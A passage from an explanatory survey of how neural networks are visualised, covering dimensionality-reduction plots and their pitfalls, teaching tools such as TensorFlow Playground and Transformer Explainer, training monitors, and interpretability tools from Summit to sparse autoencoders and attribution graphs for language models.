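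Scaling also affects what a matrix shows. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) draws a matrix of tokens (the pieces into which a model divides its input) against latents, which are features that a second network extracts from the model's activations. The raw values were difficult to analyse, so by default the program scales each column separately, then clusters and sorts the columns. Scaling by column makes it easy to see whether a latent responds to a few tokens or to nearly all of them, but it also makes a weak latent look as strong as a powerful one, as in separately scaled heatmaps. The user can switch to scaling by row or turn scaling off. The program also filters out, as noise, latents in the top 2% for average activation or for how often they are active.

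### Scatter plots after dimensionality reduction

The digit classifier's hidden layer produces 30 activations for each image. Dimensionality reduction converts these to two coordinates, so each image can be drawn as a point on a scatter plot. If the 4s and 9s form separate clusters, the network has probably separated the two digits by that layer. How much else the plot shows depends on the reduction algorithm.

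Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to it, and plots the points along these two. Each axis is a weighted sum of the 30 activations, so its meaning can be worked out. Unless the program stretches the axes, distances in the plot are never larger than in the full data, so two clouds that are far apart in the plot are at least that far apart in the full data. Clouds that overlap in the plot may still be separate in a direction that it leaves out. PCA also gives the share of the total spread that the two axes retain. If that share is 30%, an overlap in the plot is weak evidence that the clouds overlap in the full data.

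T-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE) has a different goal, which is to keep close neighbours together. It first converts distances in the original data into a closeness for each pair of points. The closeness of point j to point i follows a bell curve centred on i:

closeness of j to i ∝ exp(−d² / 2σᵢ²)

Here d is the distance between the two points and σᵢ is the width of the curve. The program chooses each width so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets this number, called the perplexity. The program then averages the closeness from i to j with the closeness from j to i, and rescales the results so that the values pᵢⱼ of all pairs add up to 1.

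Next, the program places the points on a flat map, often at random, and computes a second set of values qᵢⱼ from their distances there. These use a curve with a heavier tail, 1/(1 + d²), which gives moderately distant points more room. Finally, it moves the points step by step to reduce the mismatch between the two sets:

C = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

A pair with a large p and a small q adds a lot to C, so minimising C tends to keep neighbours together. Pairs with a tiny p add almost nothing, so distances between clusters can mislead. With a width of 1, the bell curve gives a value of 0.61 at a distance of 1, about 0.000004 at a distance of 5, and about 2 × 10⁻²² at a distance of 10. Clusters at distances of 10 and 20 both have a closeness of practically zero. Placing the second cluster further away than the first therefore barely reduces C, and the map may well place it nearer.

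Cluster size is also unreliable. Because t-SNE adapts its kernel widths to the local density, a tight cluster and a loose one can appear about equally large. Hohman and colleagues also warn that t-SNE is sensitive to its settings, so it helps to check whether a pattern persists with a different perplexity and random start.

Uniform manifold approximation and projection (UMAP) first links each point to a small number of nearest neighbours, commonly 15, and weights the links by closeness. It then looks for a map in which linked points are close together. Unlike t-SNE, it explicitly penalises each unlinked pair that ends up close together. UMAP is usually faster than t-SNE on large datasets, and a good starting layout can preserve some of the data's overall arrangement. But the links contain little or no information about how far apart two separate clusters were, so the gaps between clusters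 on the map should be read with the same caution.

If a t-SNE or UMAP plot shows the 4s touching the 9s, with the 1s on the far side of the map, the network may represent some 4s and 9s in similar ways. This is worth confirming by listing the nearest neighbours on all 30 activations. The plot does not establish that the 1s resemble the 4s less than the 0s do. Adding a third dimension helps less than one might expect because, as Hohman and colleagues note, exact distances in a three-dimensional space are hard to compare on a flat screen.

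### Parallel coordinates

Parallel coordinates avoid this loss of information by giving each variable its own axis and drawing each sample as a line across all the axes. If the lines between two neighbouring axes are roughly parallel, the two variables rise together, and if they cross in the middle, one variable falls as the other rises. The user can usually select a range on one axis and see where those samples lie on the others.

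The reader can make this comparison only between adjacent axes. Thirty activations form 435 pairs, but only 29 are adjacent in any one ordering, so the order of the axes largely determines what a reader notices. Thousands of samples also merge into a solid band. La Rosa and colleagues mention sorting the axes and clustering or sampling the lines as remedies. The encoding works best with a few variables that are meaningful on their own. For example, the lines for a rejected loan application and its counterfactual coincide except at the features that would have to change. The slope of a line between income and age has no meaning because each axis has its own scale.

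### Line, bar and area charts

Line charts, bar charts and histograms encode numbers as positions and lengths, so people can read the values fairly precisely. Line charts suit ordered values, such as the loss after each epoch. Bar charts suit separate items, such as the ten outputs of the digit classifier. Histograms are bar charts that show how often values occur, and they suit large sets of weights.

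Bar and line charts can mislead. The digit classifier got 9,129 test images right after its first epoch and 9,542 at its best. If the vertical axis of a bar chart starts at 9,000, the second bar is more than four times as tall as the first, though the improvement is less than 5%. Line charts are less prone to this problem because readers look at slope rather than length, but a stretched axis can still make random variation look like a trend. An overall figure can also hide changes in individual classes. For example, the total number of correct images may rise while the number of correct 9s falls.

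Area charts stack several quantities to show how their shares change, for instance how often a game-playing agent chooses each action over time. Only the bottom layer has a flat baseline. The layers above it shift with those beneath them, so a steady share may appear to change.

### Annotated words and glyphs

Designers have few ways to show scores in text, because readers need the words in order and at a legible size. They usually tint the words, so that a reader can see which scored highest while still reading the sentence. One weakness is the word-length effect that Schuff and colleagues measured. Another is that each word gets only one score, so separate tints can't show that "not bad" means something neither word means alone. Designers can draw arcs between words instead, but a sentence of 20 words has 190 pairs, so drawing them all produces the hairball again.

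Word clouds discard order and use size to show importance. They give a quick impression of what a group of neurons responds to, but long words look more important than short ones of the same type size, and a word's position often has no meaning.

A glyph is a small symbol in which several properties each represent a different number. One glyph might use colour for the layer of an attention head (one of several units that compute attention in parallel within a layer), size for the head's importance and a ring for its average attention distance. Glyphs save space and can sit inside other charts, for instance in place of the dots in a scatter plot. But the reader first has to learn what each property represents, and some properties stand out more than others regardless of which number matters most. Size is especially risky because if a designer maps a number to the radius of a circle, doubling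 the number quadruples the area.

### How the data limits the choice

The table lists the usual encodings for each type of input. Most of the third column follows from the second, because position can't encode anything else if it already represents something.

| Input | What position already represents | Usual encodings |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Place in the picture, in both directions | Heatmap over the image; sample images for learned features |
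| Text | Order of the words | Tinted words; matrices and node-link diagrams for attention; word clouds |
| Time series | Time, in one direction | Line and area charts, with colour for the scores |
| Tables | Nothing fixed | Bar charts, parallel coordinates, sortable tables |
| Graphs | Nothing fixed, but the links must be visible | Node-link diagrams, or matrices if there are many links |

For tables, the designer can show attribution scores by position or length. Ten scores are much easier to read precisely from a bar chart than from ten shades.

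La Rosa and colleagues' survey supports the idea that the type of data often determines the visual encoding. Among the systems that show feature attribution, all 12 for images use heatmaps, most of the 15 for text use node-link diagrams to represent attention, and line charts are common in the nine for time series. The type of data had much less influence on the algorithms that these systems use to analyse it, which fits the explanation above because an algorithm such as clustering doesn't take up space on the screen.

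The choice of encoding also depends on the reader's question. *Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations* (Nuthalapati, Hinds and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a model that predicts the progression of diabetes from tables of patient data. A heatmap of the attributions has one row for each feature and one column for each patient. To find out whether two features have related attributions, the user has to compare the shades in two rows, patient by patient. A scatter plot of one feature's attributions against the other's lets the user check this directly, and in this case it shows no relationship.

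In the second example, the user wrongly concludes from a scatter plot of blood pressure against its attribution that blood pressure raises the prediction for most patients. Scatter plots show relationships well, but they make it hard to compare counts because crowded points take up little space. Nuthalapati and colleagues redraw the same attributions as a beeswarm plot, which moves points aside so that they don't overlap. The new plot shows that blood pressure lowered the prediction for the larger group of patients.

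## How are visualisations used in teaching, design and training?

Some visualisations are used before anyone relies on a finished model. Students use them to learn what a network does, developers to check that they have built the network they intended, and engineers to see whether training is going well while they can still stop it.

### Teaching with a network that trains on the page

*Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (Smilkov, Carter and colleagues, 2017) describes TensorFlow Playground, a web page where learners train a tiny network without writing code. Each input is a point in a square, described by two numbers, x₁ and x₂. In the classification tasks, the network has to separate two groups of points. The learner picks one of four artificial datasets, from well-separated clusters to interleaved spirals, and decides how much noise to add. The learner also sets the number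 of layers and neurons, the activation function (the last step in each neuron's arithmetic), the learning rate and a few other options, then presses "play".

During training, the lines between neurons change thickness and colour with the weights, and a small graph shows the loss. Each neuron also contains a heatmap of its output for every point in the square. This is possible only because the network has two inputs, which the heatmap's two axes can represent. A similar picture for the digit classifier would need 784 dimensions.

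The heatmaps show how the network builds complicated boundaries from simple ones. Neurons in the first hidden layer divide the square with a straight line, and later neurons combine these divisions into curved regions. The learner can also supply extra inputs such as x₁² and x₂². Suppose one group of points forms a disc and the other a ring around it. No straight line separates them, but a network with no hidden layers can do it if it receives the squares, because its boundary is then:

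w₁x₁² + w₂x₂² + b = 0

With both weights at 1 and b at −0.25, this is a circle of radius 0.5. The learner can see that the choice of inputs replaces computation that hidden layers would otherwise have to perform.

Failed runs are also instructive. In one example from Smilkov and colleagues, the learning rate is at its maximum and the network never learns to classify the points. The thick lines and the heatmaps' stark contrasts hint at a general problem. The digit classifier failed in a similar way with a learning rate of 100, but there was no such hint in its score. In the Playground, the learner can lower the rate and try again within seconds.

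The Playground's web address records every setting, so a teacher can prepare a series of configurations and share them as links. According to *GAN Lab* (2018), which presents a similar tool for networks that generate data, Google built the Playground into a course for its employees and later opened the course to the public. Newer tools still imitate the design, including the one in *Quantum Machine Learning Playground* (2025). There is much less evidence that people learn from the Playground. Smilkov and colleagues didn't test what anyone had learned, though they mention onlookers who gasped when a network had trouble fitting the spiral data, and Reddit users who competed to solve the problem.

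### Teaching with a network that is already trained

CNN Explainer omits live training to show a more realistic network. Wang and colleagues point out that learners may find it hard to apply what they learn from artificial two-dimensional data to real images. They considered showing training, but the browser would have had to download many images and the network would have learned slowly. Learners therefore can't change the weights, but they can upload an image and see how every activation map changes, or adjust settings such as the kernel's step size in a separate diagram.

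The network distinguishes ten classes and gets 70.8% of its validation images right, so learners soon come across mistakes. One student uploaded a photograph of a pizza topped with bell peppers. "Pizza" was one of the ten classes, but the network gave "bell pepper" a probability of 0.71 and "ladybug" 0.2. The student suggested that a red dot might explain the "ladybug" score, which is plausible, but activation maps alone can't confirm it.

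Wang and colleagues watched 16 students use the program. On a seven-point scale, the students' average ratings were above 6 for everything except how easy the program was to understand. Several beginners wanted more guidance, and some learned how to compute a layer without learning why the network needs it. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether a textbook would have worked as well.

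Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024) did make such a comparison in *Transformer Explainer*. Their program explains transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, by running a small one, GPT-2, in the browser. The learner types a text, and bands show the path of its tokens through the network to a list of possible next tokens. The bands resemble those of a Sankey diagram, but their width represents how many numbers describe a token at that point, so they can widen without implying that anything has been added to the flow. To avoid clutter, the program shows only one block of layers and one attention head at a time.

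The learner can also change the temperature, a setting that determines how strongly the model favours its highest-scoring tokens. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability at temperature T is:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

With only two candidates, whose scores are 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 88% at a temperature of 0.5, 73% at 1 and 62% at 2. People often describe temperature as a "creativity" control, and Cho and colleagues hoped that seeing the probabilities change would correct this. It didn't work for everyone, since one participant praised the program for showing "how much creativity I want it to have".

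For the main study, Cho and colleagues recruited people online who knew little about generative AI and randomly assigned them to the program, a popular blog post or a popular video. Each had up to 45 minutes to study and then took a seven-question quiz without the material. The 30 people who used the program answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, significantly more than either other group (p = 0.021 for each one-sided comparison). People who watched the video rated their understanding about as highly as those who used the program, but scored lower.

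This is better evidence than enthusiastic comments, but it has limits. Participants took the quiz straight after the session, so it doesn't show what they remembered a week later. Cho and colleagues also excluded 38 of the 128 participants, mostly for not engaging with the material, which could affect the comparison if the three formats lost different kinds of people. The result also doesn't show that the graphics alone made the difference. Participants rated a card with step-by-step text as the most helpful feature, which fits the complaints of the beginners who used CNN Explainer.

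### Checking a design

Developers can find it hard to see a network's structure by reading the code that defines it. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, converts the code into a dataflow graph. Each node is an operation, such as a multiplication, and each edge carries an array of numbers from one operation to the next. Typical graphs have many thousands of nodes, according to the documentation for *TensorBoard*, TensorFlow's visualisation program.

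The TensorFlow Graph Visualizer, which Wongsuphasawat, Smilkov and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Dataflow Graphs of Deep Learning Models in TensorFlow*, present, turns this graph into a diagram that people can read. Standard layout programs produce a tangle even for a model with a single layer, so the visualiser first simplifies the graph:

1. It takes out constants and the operations that only log data. Each of these connects to just one other operation, so no path through the graph breaks.
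2. It groups the remaining operations by name. Developers can name operations like files in folders, for instance "hidden/weights" and "hidden/biases", and the visualiser places both in a box labelled "hidden".
3. It merges all the edges between two groups into one. It can then lay out each group separately, which is faster and keeps the rest of the diagram stable when the user opens a box.
4. It moves nodes with very many connections to the side. The operations that compute gradients or save the model connect to nearly every layer, and drawing those lines would bury the main path from input to output. Small icons replace the lines.

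At first the user sees only the outermost boxes. Double-clicking a box reveals the boxes or operations inside it. The user can also move any node at the side back into the main diagram. Boxes with the same internal structure have the same colour, so if a developer meant to build three identical layers and one has a different colour, the code probably has an error.

Wongsuphasawat and colleagues collected feedback through a questionnaire at Google, a mailing list and comments on public articles. One user valued the diagram as a way to "verify that we got what we intended". Many users renamed operations until the diagram matched their own idea of the model, especially before sharing it. Renaming makes the diagram clearer but less useful for checking the model, because the grouping then reflects the developer's expectations. The connections still come from the code, so a missing link between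 two boxes remains visible, but a wrong link inside a closed box is hidden.

Later models became too large for this approach too. *Model Explorer* (Li and Jin, 2024) describes a newer Google program that keeps the nested boxes but computes a layer's layout only when the user opens it. It can also show two graphs side by side, for example a model before and after a developer converts it to run on a phone. Li and Jin demonstrate the program's speed on a random graph with 50,000 nodes and 5,000 edges, which it redraws 60 times a second. But a connected graph with that many nodes would need at least 49,999 edges, so the demonstration doesn't show that people could read a real model that large.

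Developers can use these diagrams to spot differences between a network and its design, but they have to train the network and observe the result to find out whether 30 hidden neurons are enough for reading digits.

### Watching a network learn

The most common visualisation of training is a loss curve, and engineers can diagnose some problems from it alone. If the loss keeps falling on the training images but starts to rise on separate test images, the network is learning details that don't generalise, and the engineer can stop the run. A flat curve is harder to interpret because it can have many causes.

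Activations can narrow these down. In the digit classifier, the slope of the function σ depends on the activation a:

σ′(z) = a(1 − a)

The slope of the sigmoid function is 0.25 when the activation is 0.5, but only about 0.001 when it is 0.999. A very high learning rate can change the weights so much that most neurons are stuck near 0 or 1, where the gradients are tiny and learning almost stops. A histogram of activations would then have a spike at each end, which suggests that the cause is the learning rate or the starting weights rather than, for example, wrong labels.

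A histogram doesn't show which neurons are stuck, or whether they are the same ones as before. DeepEyes, as Choo and Liu describe it, monitors a network in real time, highlights neurons and layers that have become stable, and lets the user remove filters (the kernels of a convolutional layer) with very low activations. A much simplified version for the digit classifier could work like this:

1. *Record.* After each epoch, the program runs the same 1,000 images through the network and saves the 30 hidden activations for each, or 30,000 numbers.
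2. *Reduce.* For each neuron, it computes the average activation and the average change since the previous epoch, which leaves 60 numbers.
3. *Show.* It draws a matrix with a row for each neuron and a column for each epoch, and shades each cell by the amount of change. Rows fade as neurons settle.
4. *Decide.* If every row has faded and accuracy is still poor, another ten epochs will probably not help, and the engineer can stop the run and change the design. If six neurons have hardly any activation on any image, the engineer can remove them, and with them 4,770 of the network's 23,860 weights and biases.

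The loss curve would have supported the decision to stop, but not the decision to remove those six neurons.

However, the reduced numbers can mislead. A neuron may be stable because it has learned something useful or because it is stuck, so users have to read the matrix alongside the loss. A low average can also hide a neuron that responds strongly to one rare way of writing a 7. The rule about low activation misses neurons whose output is always close to 1, which also carry no information about the image.

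DGMTracker looks for the causes of training failures in networks that generate data. Choo and Liu report that it uses a sampling algorithm and a credit assignment algorithm, which traces a result back to what contributed to it, to detect which parts of the input images make training fail. This is much more informative than a loss curve, which at best shows when the failure began.

Choo and Liu noted in 2018 that most systems analyse training only after it has ended. Chatzimparmpas (2025), in *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, examined 18 surveys and found that 11 still list support for training in real time as a core challenge. If a run takes hours, an engineer who sees early results can intervene in it, rather than wait for an analysis that, even if perfect, can only improve the next run.

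### Storage, delay and moving targets

Recording a network during training quickly produces a lot of data. At four bytes per number, a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights and biases) of the digit classifier takes up about 95 kilobytes. The activations of its 40 neurons outside the input layer take up another 1.6 megabytes for the 10,000 test images. Saving both after each of 30 epochs would take about 51 megabytes, but saving them after each of the 5,000 training steps in every epoch would take over 250 gigabytes.

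The problem is far worse for language models. A model with seven billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes per checkpoint. If it has 32 layers and each represents a token with 4,096 numbers, saving the output of every layer for a million tokens adds about 262 gigabytes per checkpoint. A program for such a model has to summarise activations as it computes them and discard the originals, so someone must decide what to look for before training starts.

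Measuring also delays training. In an example from TensorFlow's documentation, the program trains on 100 images in each of nine steps, then tests the network on the full test set of 10,000 images in the tenth. Training on an image takes perhaps three times as much computation as testing on it, because the program also has to compute gradients. Every ten steps, the program therefore does the equivalent of 2,700 image tests while training and 10,000 while measuring. That hardly matters if the whole run takes minutes. For longer runs, engineers can measure on fewer images or less often, but measurements 100 steps apart may miss a problem that lasts 50 steps.

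Pictures from different checkpoints are also hard to compare. If the program runs t-SNE separately on each checkpoint, the 4s may be at the top left after one epoch and at the bottom right after the next, even though the network has hardly changed. Starting each map from the previous layout reduces this jumping. Alternatively, the program can compute one set of PCA axes for all checkpoints together, so that positions keep their meaning. But those axes may suit the late checkpoints better than the early ones and make the early structure look like a shapeless cloud.

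One way around the problem is to compare neighbours instead of positions. The program lists the ten images whose activations are most similar to those of a particular 9, then repeats this at the next checkpoint and counts how many images are on both lists. Rotating the map or reordering the neurons doesn't change this count, so it also works for comparing two networks that started from different random weights. Averaging the count over many images gives one line per layer, which is as easy to draw as a loss curve. The line shows when a layer stopped reorganising its inputs, but the engineer has to open the checkpoints to find out what it had learned by then.

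## How are visualisations used to show what a trained network has learned?

Once a layer has stopped reorganising its inputs, its neurons respond to a stable set of patterns. Most programs for identifying these patterns start with single neurons, then combine many of them into a picture that a person can read.

### Giving a neuron a meaning

The images in a dataset that most strongly activate a neuron give a first idea of what it responds to. Suppose the top ten images for one hidden neuron of the digit classifier were all 0s, 6s, 8s and 9s. These digits all have closed loops and curved strokes. The neuron might detect either feature, and the ten images alone can't show which.

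Activation maximisation computes an artificial input instead. The program keeps the weights fixed, starts from a random image and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the neuron's activation. It is looking for:

x* = argmaxₓ [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here a(x) is the neuron's activation for the image x. The regulariser R(x) is large for unwanted kinds of image, and λ sets how much it counts. A simple choice for R is the sum of the squared pixel values, which keeps those values from growing without limit.

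The digit classifier shows why a regulariser is necessary. Suppose a(x) is the weighted sum that a hidden neuron passes to the function σ. Without a regulariser, the program could raise this sum indefinitely by increasing every pixel with a positive weight and decreasing every pixel with a negative one. With the sum of squares as the regulariser, the best value for each pixel is xᵢ = wᵢ/(2λ), so the best image is a picture of the neuron's 784 weights.

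Neurons in deeper layers have no such formula, and the search often produces a finely speckled image that activates the neuron strongly but does not look like a photograph. A regulariser that penalises differences between neighbouring pixels discourages such speckle, but a large regularisation weight λ will produce a smooth image even if the neuron responds to fine textures.

*Summit* (Hohman, Park et al., 2019) combines artificial images with patches from the dataset. The program represents each neuron by an artificial image. When the user points at it, the program also shows the ten dataset patches that activate the neuron most, and the user can flick through four more artificial images generated to differ from one another. The patches help when an artificial image is hard to interpret, and the artificial images may show which part of the patches matters.

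### From one neuron to a whole class

Summit explains InceptionV1, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Its basic unit is the channel, the output of one kernel. The program builds a diagram for each class in four steps:

1. *Aggregate activations.* For each image, Summit records the highest value in each channel's activation map. In every layer, it marks the strongest channels, up to about 3% of the layer's total, and counts how often it marks each channel across all images of the class. A channel that it marks for 900 of 1,200 images scores 900.
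2. *Aggregate influence.* Each channel adds up contributions from the channels of the previous layer. Summit takes the highest value in each contribution, marks the five largest contributors to each channel, and counts these across the images too.
3. *Select a subgraph.* The counts define a graph with a few thousand channels and a few hundred thousand connections, which is far too many to draw. Summit ranks the channels with personalised PageRank. This algorithm imagines a walker who follows connections at random, favouring those with high counts, and sometimes jumps to a channel that is often active for the class. The channels that the walker visits most rank highest, and Summit keeps the top ones in each layer.
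4. *Draw the result.* Each layer becomes a row, with the last layer at the top. Each channel appears as its artificial image, scaled by its activation count, and thicker lines mean more influence. The drawing reads like a flow diagram, but the widths count images.

The diagram for the tench, a yellow-brown fish, surprised Hohman and colleagues because its early layers contained many detectors for fingers, hands and people but none for fish or water. The first detectors for fish and scales appeared in a middle layer. The researchers checked the training images and found that most showed a person holding the fish. The diagram for the lionfish, which has venomous spines and is rarely held, had no detectors for fingers, hands or people.

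The diagram doesn't establish Hohman and colleagues' conclusion that the network uses people to recognise a tench, though the conclusion may well be true. Channels that detect hands will be active on any photograph with hands in it, whatever the network then does with that information. The lines only connect neighbouring layers and stop before the output, so none of them shows how much a channel changed the score for "tench". Covering the hands in some photographs and checking whether the score falls would be a better test. Summit also misses inhibition, because a channel that mainly suppresses another will not be among the other's largest contributors.

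High counts can also be meaningless. Hohman and colleagues found five channels that were strongly active regardless of what the image showed, including one that responded to the frame of the picture. They excluded these channels and recomputed every diagram.

To help users choose a class, Summit plots all 1,000 classes with UMAP, based on the activation counts in a chosen layer. Some classes move a lot between layers. The horse cart starts near machines such as the harvester and the snowplough, moves towards bison and oxen in the middle layers, and ends near machines again. This movement fits its diagram, which contains both wheels and horses.

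### Starting from words or from groups of inputs

Activation maximisation doesn't work directly on text, because a program can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't make a word slightly more like "she". Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, get around this with RNNVis, which measures how each hidden unit reacts to words that actually occur. A recurrent network updates its hidden state h after every word, so the program averages the change over all n occurrences of a word w:

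ŝ(w) = (1/n) Σ (h⁽ᵗ⁾ − h⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾)

If a unit changes by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 at three occurrences of "she", its expected response to "she" is 0.4. The words with the largest responses, positive or negative, serve as the unit's explanation.

Ming and colleagues found that nearly every word changes nearly every unit, so explaining the units one at a time would be tedious and miss the overall arrangement. RNNVis therefore clusters units and words together, pairing each group of units with a group of words it responds to. It draws the units as small squares packed into "memory chips" and the words as word clouds, with links whose width and colour show the strength and sign of the average response. The program can display about 2,000 units in up to 20 clusters. In one network with 600 units per layer, "he" and "she" produced similar responses while "for" produced a very different one, which suggests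 the network had learned to distinguish pronouns from prepositions.

A word can have opposite effects on the same unit in different contexts, and averaging can hide this, as it can with clusters of weights. Ming and colleagues partly make up for the problem with another view, which shows how each cluster changes from word to word in a particular sentence.

*ACTIVIS* (Kahng, Andrews and colleagues, 2017) presents a tool that lets users choose how to group inputs, whereas Summit groups them by class and RNNVis by word. The team developed it with more than 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists at Facebook, which deployed it on its machine-learning platform. ActiVis draws a matrix with a column for each neuron in a layer and a row for each input or group of inputs, but does not try to name the neurons. A group's row shows average activations. The user might compare all questions containing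 "where" with a single question the network got wrong, then sort the columns to make similar rows easier to spot. Pointing at a group also highlights its members in a t-SNE plot.

In an example from Kahng and colleagues, a network sorts questions into six categories and often labels questions about numbers as requests for descriptions. Many of these questions begin with "What is", such as "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" The user groups all the "What is" questions and sees no clear pattern in the group's row of average activations, which suggests to her that the network can't yet distinguish the different kinds of "What is" question. This is weak evidence, because an average can hide differences within the group. Splitting the group by correct category would show whether the network distinguishes them.

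### Imitating the network with rules

Another approach trains a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate the network's answers, without examining its neurons. *RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) uses a list of IF-THEN rules as the surrogate, and is for experts in fields such as medicine who know little about machine learning. It estimates how the training data is distributed, draws artificial samples from that distribution and has the network label them. It then trains the rule list on the labelled samples, so the list learns the network's mistakes as well as its correct answers. The first rule in the list that fits an input determines its class.

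RuleMatrix draws each rule as a row and each input feature as a column. A cell contains a small histogram of the feature, with a shaded box over the range the rule requires. Each feature stays in the same column, so conditions are easier to compare across rules than in written text. A Sankey diagram on the left shows how much data each rule captures.

However tidy the matrix looks, it is only informative if the rules behave like the network. Ming and colleagues measure this as fidelity, the share of inputs for which the rule list R and the network F give the same answer:

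fidelity = (1/|X|) Σ [F(x) = R(x)]

The bracket is 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they don't, and X is the set of inputs. On seven small datasets, the average fidelity for neural networks ranged from 86.8% to 97.9%. Fidelity can make a surrogate look better than it is. If a network rejects 90% of loan applications, a single rule that rejects everyone has a fidelity of 90% without explaining which applicants get a loan.

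RuleMatrix therefore shows a separate fidelity beside each rule, since a reader might otherwise trust a rule that rarely matches the network. It colours a rule green if its fidelity is above 80%, which is rather generous, because a green rule may still fail to match the network for nearly one input in five. Ming and colleagues could usually raise fidelity by drawing more samples, but the rule lists then became much longer. Readability is separate from fidelity. In *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022), participants used tree drawings of rules to perform non-trivial tasks with very high accuracy, but this is little evidence of how well the rules matched the model.

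Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, in *DeforestVis* (2024), consider neural networks too complex for extracting rules directly to be practical. With images, for example, a rule about the colour of one pixel means nothing to a reader, and a tree of such rules would be enormous. *Visualizing Surrogate Decision Trees of Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Jia, Lin and colleagues, presents CNN2DT, which keeps the part of the network that turns an image into features and uses a decision tree to imitate only the part that turns those features into a label.

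The tree's questions are then about neurons, such as whether neuron 28 is at most 46.5589. To make them readable, CNN2DT compares the region where a neuron is active, M, with regions that people have labelled as eyes, ears and so on, L:

IoU(M, L) = area of overlap / area of union

A neuron is named after the label with the highest score, however low that score is. If a neuron scored 0.06 for "eye", 0.04 for "muzzle" and 0.01 for "ear", it would be named "eye", and the question would become one about eyes, although the neuron hardly overlaps with them.

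In one of CNN2DT's use cases, the network classifies 89.5% of images correctly, and the decision tree has a fidelity of 75%, meaning it agrees with the network on 75% of images. If both figures refer to the same images, the tree disagrees with the network on 25% of them and the network is wrong on only 10.5%, so the tree could disagree with the network on every image the network misclassifies. Someone who wants to use the tree to explain mistakes needs to know its fidelity on the misclassified images, which can't be calculated from the overall fidelity.

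### When one neuron has several meanings

The main objection to most of these programs is that a single neuron can respond to unrelated patterns. Jia and colleagues list this among the limitations of CNN2DT. If the neuron called "eye" also responds to wheels, a branch of the tree that seems to be about eyes may be sorting cars. Summit has the same problem, since the ten patches that activate a neuron most strongly may all show one pattern even if the neuron responds almost as strongly to another. The additional artificial images can reveal a second pattern, but they don't separate it from the first.

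A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. It converts the layer's activations x into a longer list of features z, then tries to reconstruct x from them:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function f sets negative values to zero or does something similar. Training keeps x̂ close to x while penalising or limiting the number of active features, so the autoencoder has to describe each activation pattern with only a few features. A neuron that responds to both eyes and wheels can then contribute to a separate feature for each.

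*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) applies this to Gemma-2-2b, a language model with 26 layers. Each layer represents a token as 2,304 numbers, which that layer's autoencoder converts into 16,384 features. That makes 425,984 features, too many to read through. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, has written a short description of each feature based on the texts that activate it most, but these descriptions are often unreliable. ConceptViz helps users find and check the features for a concept in three steps.

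*Identification.* The user types a concept, and the program compares it with the feature descriptions. It then ranks the layers by how many of the 10, 100 and 1,000 closest descriptions each contains. It can suggest a clearer query if the word is ambiguous.

*Interpretation.* A UMAP plot shows the features of the chosen layer, with clusters marked by colour and the query by a pin. The positions are based on the wording of the descriptions, so two features with similar descriptions are neighbours even if the model uses them differently. Another chart helps to find bad descriptions by ranking text samples by how strongly they activate a feature and how well they match its description. If the description is good, the samples lie near the diagonal.

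To validate an interpretation of a feature, the user enters new text and sees which tokens activate the feature. The program can also add a multiple of the feature's column in W_dec to the model's activations while the model generates text, which strengthens or suppresses the feature without changing any weights. If the feature represents plants, strengthening it should make the model write more about plants.

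One user searched for "plant" and found a feature in the fourth layer whose description mentioned plants. One of the samples far from the diagonal used "plant" to mean a factory, so the feature seemed to respond to the word as well as to its botanical meaning. Strengthening the feature made the model mention more plants when it continued a sentence about a garden, and suppressing it shifted the text away from them.

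Li and colleagues asked 12 computer science students, all of whom already had some understanding of sparse autoencoders, to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and then explore a concept of their own. Average ratings on the ten questions ranged from 4.33 out of 5 (ease of learning the program) to 4.67 (workflow and willingness to use the program again). The study had no comparison group and reported ratings and comments, not whether the students found the right features, so it mainly shows that they liked the program.

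Sparse autoencoders only partly resolve the objection about multiple meanings. Many of their features are more specific than neurons, but Li and colleagues describe one that responded to superhero names and a range of unrelated texts. The "plant" feature also covers two meanings of the word. ConceptViz makes such cases easier to notice than a display that showed only the automatic description would.

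### Attribution graphs for language models

Strengthening a feature can show that it affects the output, but not which other features the effect passes through. Attribution graphs try to show these intermediate features. The survey *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) includes two works from the AI company Anthropic, by Ameisen and colleagues and by Lindsey and colleagues, that draw such graphs for language models. Each graph covers one prompt and the token that follows it. Summit's diagrams are also called attribution graphs, but each summarises a whole class of images.

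The features in these graphs come from transcoders, close relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict a layer's output from its input. Together they form a replacement for part of the model. A node in the graph stands for one of four things:

- a token of the prompt;
- a feature that is active at a particular token;
- a possible next token;
- an error, meaning the part of a layer's output that the features fail to reproduce.

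An edge shows how much one node directly adds to or subtracts from another on this prompt. The calculation keeps the model's attention weights fixed at their values for the prompt, so the effects add up. In a well-known example, the prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph has a path from "Dallas" to features for Texas, and from there to the answer, "Austin". Clicking on a feature opens the texts that activate it most, and users can merge nodes with similar meanings. On Neuronpedia, the website that supplied the feature data for ConceptViz, people can generate and explore their own graphs.

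The graphs leave out a lot. Because the attention weights are fixed, the edges can show what information moved from one token to another but not why the model attended to that token. Readers can't interpret the error nodes. Inactive features don't appear, even if the answer depended on their being switched off. The program also removes weak nodes and edges to keep the graph readable, and merging nodes by hand can make a path look simpler than it is.

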